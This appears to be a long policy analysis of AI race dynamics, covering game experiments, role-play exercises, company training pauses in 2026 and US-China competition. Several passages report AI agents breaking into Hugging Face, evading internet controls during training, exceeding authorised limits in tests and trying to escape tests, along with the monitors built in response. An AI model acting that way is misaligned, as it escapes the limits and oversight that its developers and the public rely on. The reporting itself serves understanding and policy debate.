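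The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a fifth to a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were. This difference was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When only the rival had just played Unsafe, position made almost no difference. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play when the regression's terms are added up. So careful players may have become less careful when they fell behind, but there is no sign that reckless players became more careful once they led.

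The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people careless, because it had no comparison group of people developing alone. People often copy their opponent's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas too, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so this copying may have nothing to do with technology.

Copying matters for a slowdown because Safe moves also made Safe replies more likely. However, the participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. AI companies know far less about each other's unreleased models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow detection can keep firms racing.

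A setback in the experiment hit only the winner, which is the biggest difference from the feared AI disaster. Under the 90 percent cap, a player could therefore do better by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always played Unsafe, a player who stayed half a step behind would collect about 17 points in a nine-round race, while one who kept level could expect 7. Staying behind would not protect anyone if a failed AI system could kill everyone. The experiment therefore does not test Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument that firms may join a race because its disaster would hit them anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han list the winner-only risk among the study's limitations, and suggest that future experiments include monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

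### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models, with copies of the same model playing against each other. The team includes both of the human study's authors. Five of the seven models are small, cheap ones from OpenAI and Google, although the paper's subtitle calls the players frontier models.

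The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

The next table shows how often each player chose Unsafe under each cap. The human figures leave out the first round, and each figure for a language model comes from only ten races. The top row shows the prediction of the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment, run with the model's main settings.

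| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

In theory, Unsafe play should almost vanish under the highest cap, but among people it did not. Fernández Domingos and Han could make the theory fit people's choices better only by assuming that players imitate success weakly and often switch strategy at random. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, changed more sharply, playing Unsafe on nearly every decision under the lowest cap and on almost none under the highest.

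Two groups can also have similar averages but play differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each group's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers also sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two.

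The models were also very easy to steer. Some versions of the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, and going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter can therefore make a simulated AI company look careful or reckless by changing a sentence. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played.

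The seven models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended partly on which letter stood for which word. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

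The same study extended the race to three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily. These results are a weak test of the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt.

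Researchers still have good reason to try such simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which language models play states in nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people, but that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning matches that of humans. When Pham and colleagues made this comparison for the AI race, they found more differences than matches.

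### Role-playing companies and governments

Role-playing exercises include negotiation, spying, elections and war, which an online game played for £2 leaves out, but they are much less controlled. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

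Four teams play, usually the United States, China and one technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between making AI more capable, making it safer and building products. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game ends when one or more teams build an AI system that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, or when a conflict stops them. Any team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe.

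When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments how important safety was while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay the final system because of imminent safety concerns, and no team ever took it. In quite a few games, the side in second place launched an attack to stop the leader, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman warn about.

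Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. After teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Hurried deals near the end mostly failed. Games went best when the players had built trust over years and agreed on strict checks. Pausing before anybody reached the most advanced AI also often led to a better ending.

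Much of this reflects how the designers built the game. They gave companies a head start over governments unless the governments acted early, and set a faster pace of AI progress than they expected at the time. They also assumed that safety work improves the final dice roll, so it is unsurprising that pauses helped. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up their own recollections. They had standard notes for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

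The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. The published breakdown names no government body, though it lists three groups only as "other". Most sessions took place in Britain or online, and none in China, so the facilitators' observation that players representing China were at least as careful as those representing the United States is mostly evidence of how Western players imagine China.

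It is harder to blame the rules for the players' refusal to delay at the end, since they could have delayed and most knew why it might be wise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that nearly every game had at least one team arguing for safety. But a session lasted four to five hours on average, and players who stopped just before the final roll would never have learned how the story ended. Unlike the players, a chief executive who took the same gamble would be risking real lives, including their own, but would also have investors to answer to and billions in revenue to lose by waiting.

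## What companies have done under competition

In the role-playing games, no team delayed its final system, but in 2026 real companies put off training runs and releases several times, mostly without waiting for others to do the same. So a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. The companies' own rules suggest that they doubt they could do so for long, or by enough to matter, before competitors forced them back to full speed.

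### Rules written with rivals in mind

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different dangerous capabilities require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment and to stay on the cautious side. Those conditions make the clause less alarming, but if every company adopted it, one careless release could lead to weaker safeguards across the industry.

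Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a winner can be careful only if it has a lead.

Competition may also have shortened testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, so the shorter time doesn't prove that the tests got worse.

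Companies have kept releasing products while a competitor paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the same week that OpenAI halted work on its most capable models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's later delay. Google does not appear to have waited for anyone, but these releases do not show that it sped up because others slowed down, since the models had probably been in development for months.

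### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused some of its training twice after its models broke into Hugging Face. In August it suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it was preparing for release. The suspension lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got round a block on internet access, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

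Days later, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Customers kept the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had started releasing it on 3 September, and it was still the company's flagship in early October.

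Anthropic, which had experienced similar but less severe incidents, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model. It also began an experiment in which it will not use any model that "advances the frontier" for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

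| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for coming releases | Two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face break-in | Other training, except the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks | Security and alignment | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards | An agent evaded internet controls | Work on less capable models |
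| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | It exceeded its authorised limits in tests | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Protection against theft, better alignment | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic, November | Use of new frontier models to develop stronger ones | 14 days after training | Time to study each model | Safety and security research |

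The companies did use the time to strengthen security and monitoring. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also built monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

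Alongside its November delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters to protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

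The longest delay of the year was to the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a programmer who uses Anthropic's models, quotes the remark. If Amodei is right, the company lost more by holding back Mythos than it is likely to lose by starting a training run six weeks late. However, a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, a problem the 14-day rule is meant to address.

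A company might slow down for commercial reasons as well as for safety. On 11 September OpenAI was considering a voluntary pause and hoped its rivals would join, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It had also just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company that is short of chips may give up less by pausing a training run, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

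### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wrote in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

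He had become convinced that the time had come because AI was speeding up its own development and the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with what he regarded as fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

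- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI needed neither new legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, but not stopping. OpenAI had started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.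 He said older safety frameworks mostly dealt with finished models, but the danger now also arises during development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a careful company gets others to follow its example. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

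Access for evaluators is an example of how this might work. OpenAI promised it after Anthropic did, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the industry. But Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into both races at once, which he argues is a bad bargain if the safety standards at "the top" are still far too low.

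The sequel also contains five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before its release. They also disclose serious incidents.
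2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or firms they license, test the models. If the danger is unacceptable, the authorities can block a model's release, its internal use or further training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every such company to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
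5. **Safeguards that match capabilities.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without meeting the corresponding safety standard.

The fourth principle would change the most. The wait would be about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

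Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. His main doubt is about enforcement, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He says Anthropic already wrote one document to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

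According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected instead that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never explains how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also said that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let incumbents keep newcomers out. The second objection is weaker than the first, because the rules would not apply to a small company until it approached the frontier.

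Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubts about how far it would push these principles. In October Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law. The sequel is much stricter than that draft, but it doesn't name a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.

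Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei seemed open to a universal pause in January but rejected pausing in November, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first. A pause that included those states would remove that objection, but he also believes AI can be built safely and will do a lot of good.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

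Hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too much smarter than them. So they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

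OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures.

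Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had presented the idea eight days earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports both problems and adds that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants these questions settled by law, while Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

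Publishing the figures could also make the race more dangerous, according to Armstrong and colleagues' model, because close competitors would learn how nearly level they are. Evaluators inside a company would not have to reveal that.

Altman and Brockman wrote in their statement that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. They also rejected the idea of a race with a single winner, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. If they are right that many companies can succeed, a company loses less by coming second than most of the formal models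 assume, and the pressure to cut corners is weaker.

### Can outsiders check a delay?

Tech Trenches objects to Anthropic's November announcement because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt, and has not promised to publish a record of how it uses a new model during the two weeks.

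Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares. It said it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to the public a month later as leadership on safety.

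The prospectus nevertheless makes the delay more credible. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason, and a company unconcerned about AI risk would also protect its most valuable asset. Amodei's essay also gives better alignment as a reason, and that is less obviously in the company's immediate commercial interest.

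Anthropic also kept selling new models. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic then paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. This is consistent with Amodei's statement in September that pacing would not halt training or progress. Because these models were already out, the delay had little effect on what customers could buy in the autumn, and any commercial cost will show up only when the next model is released late.

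OpenAI's pauses are no easier to check. In autumn 2026, companies mostly learned of each other's pauses from announcements, which falls well short of the quick detection needed in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Permanent evaluators could help, but only if they had access and were allowed to report what they saw.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

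METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader estimate, which compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic made as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

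METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considered that figure very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants rather than letting them work alone. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people gave quick answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

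The acceleration was easiest to see in models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three of these models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because it included data on unreleased models. A company can therefore progress faster internally while it holds back releases.

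Those dates also suggest how much the waiting periods would matter. The three models finished training roughly one to two months apart. If each advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would leave plenty of time to use one model in developing the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would often end after the next model had finished training, so it could prevent each model from speeding up the development of the next.

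The METR report has serious limits. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Tech Trenches adds that customers sometimes found new models worse than old ones while benchmark scores were rising. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

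Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the cuts. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason, and it shows why openness is hard in a race, since proving how fast AI is speeding up may require explaining how to speed it up.

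METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This matters for the November delay because the public relies on Anthropic's account of that too. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety framework, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against that framework.

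If Anthropic made no progress during the six-week delay and advanced at 1.9 times its old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before over the whole year. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so it probably slowed progress by less than this.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic was still a private company when it published its first essay in September, so the essay could not affect its share price. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. On 30 November, the day the sequel appeared, its shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45, according to the Associated Press.

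This doesn't show that investors rewarded caution. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close that day because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading, according to Mynavi News. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, so the share price probably reflected its expected cost before Amodei wrote about it.

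### What slowing alone has cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a treaty, a law or a promise from their competitors, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would rule out. Neither company visibly lost its place among the leaders as a result. But some of this restraint was in their own interest. Better security protects a company from theft, lawsuits and another embarrassing break-in. A pause to improve security may be worthwhile for the company even if nobody else pauses, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would give up an advantage mainly to protect everyone else.

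The Mythos delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence, because each company had a product it could have sold. But outsiders cannot measure the loss in either case. Amodei's "significant chunk" of a lead and OpenAI's "real competitive cost" are estimates by people who benefit from seeming to have made a sacrifice.

Delays probably become much more damaging to a company as they get longer. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays in a row would add up to nearly three months, which could be a company's entire lead. Under its February rule, Anthropic would pause only with a significant lead, so it would probably be reluctant to delay further at that point. A company in second or third place would have even less room to delay.

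Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives more reason for hope, because in it a company that credibly slows down leads its rivals to slow down somewhat too. So far, rivals have copied commitments about evaluators more readily than delays. Google's autumn releases don't support the model's prediction. Google's training schedule might, but people outside the company can't see it.

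## Whether governments are racing and whether they could slow down

A company can delay a model for six weeks without anyone's permission. A delay of six months or more would run into the objection that American politicians and executives raise most often, that China would overtake the United States. They argue that advanced AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power, and that the United States leads only by months. If it slowed down, China would carry on, because it has a great deal to gain by overtaking and nobody could check a promise not to. An authoritarian state would then hold a lead that it could make permanent. They conclude that even someone who is frightened of AI should want the more careful side to stay in front.

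In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million planning military strategy and 10 million developing weapons. He writes that a country three years behind such a rival could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, because human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and an automated drone army might not.

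*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes American officials of both parties making the same case more bluntly. Vice President Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything else.

The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

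1. China is trying to reach the same goal.
2. It is close enough to overtake the United States.
3. It would not slow down if the United States did.
4. A lead would be decisive.

### Is China racing for the same thing?

China competes hard in AI, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the related lobbying came from technology companies, which gain from light regulation.

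Chinese policy documents give some support to this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, with targets of more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies are more ambitious. A month after the plan appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army also wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but it does not need superintelligence for that.

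The first premise is therefore true of some Chinese companies but unproven for the Chinese government. A government racing in secret might look much the same from outside as one that isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier AI chip, under licence. An administration that believed all four premises would have little reason to let its rival buy chips, the most important input to AI.

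### How far behind is China?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, but one well-known case suggests a shorter gap. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

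In chipmaking, by contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this while defending the administration's export policy. He also said China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, which suggests it doesn't expect to depend on American chips forever.

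The next table shows how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead, assuming that the lead is six and a half months and that each side moves at a steady speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6.5 months |
| Half | Full | 13 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 26 months |
| Half | Half | Never |

A single six-week stop would use up about a fifth of the lead. The third row matters because Chinese labs get some of their speed from American ones, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. If American companies release fewer new models, Chinese labs have less to distil.

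The second premise therefore holds only if the American pause is long. It also doesn't establish what would happen after China catches up, because a country that has caught up by imitation still has to make new advances on its own.

### Would China slow down too?

Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026).

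Such remarks don't commit anyone to act. In the same few days, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", and Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead. A Chinese official who read those statements would have as much reason to doubt American restraint as Americans have to doubt China's.

The United States has not offered to slow down if China does the same, so nobody knows how China would respond. The third premise is therefore a guess, though it may be a good one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the terms of the two-lab game, China may be playing a prisoner's dilemma even if the United States would prefer an assurance game.

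A deal between the two governments also wouldn't bind anyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many groups can build a dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious one. This is a minor problem for now, because few of those groups could pay for a frontier model, but it would grow if training became cheap.

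### Would a lead be decisive?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to call AI competition a "race". Military competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when somebody got there. A temporary lead becomes a permanent victory only if the leader uses it to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They argue that politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

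They also argue that a lead in AI does not last, because knowledge spreads. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's freely available Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

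Commercial leads look fragile too, since customers switch between models based on price, speed and reliability. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for them. Suppose a single number measured how capable a lab's AI is, and that number doubled every six months. A lab six months behind would always be half as capable as the leader. If AI then took over the leader's research and cut its doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay would leave the follower 1/64 as capable, at least until its own AI sped up its research too. A lead therefore becomes decisive through acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is far from the sixfold acceleration in this example.

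Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, where China may have an advantage. They overstate that advantage when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, which is enormous for one year but roughly a third of the American total.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI can achieve. Many of China's are not connected to any network, so a better AI could not simply hack them. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

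The swordsmen in Amodei's comparison are three years behind. An American slowdown of a few months would not leave the United States so outmatched unless AI progress sped up dramatically in the meantime. If leaks let Chinese labs copy American advances within months, American labs could probably copy Chinese advances too, particularly because Chinese companies publish many of their models. People who believe that China catches up quickly by imitation therefore have less reason to think a Chinese lead would last.

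### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the risk of misalignment is a reason to race. In 2024 he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States spend some months on alignment at the most dangerous moment. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first of these claims, since the winner in that model can be cautious only in proportion to its lead.

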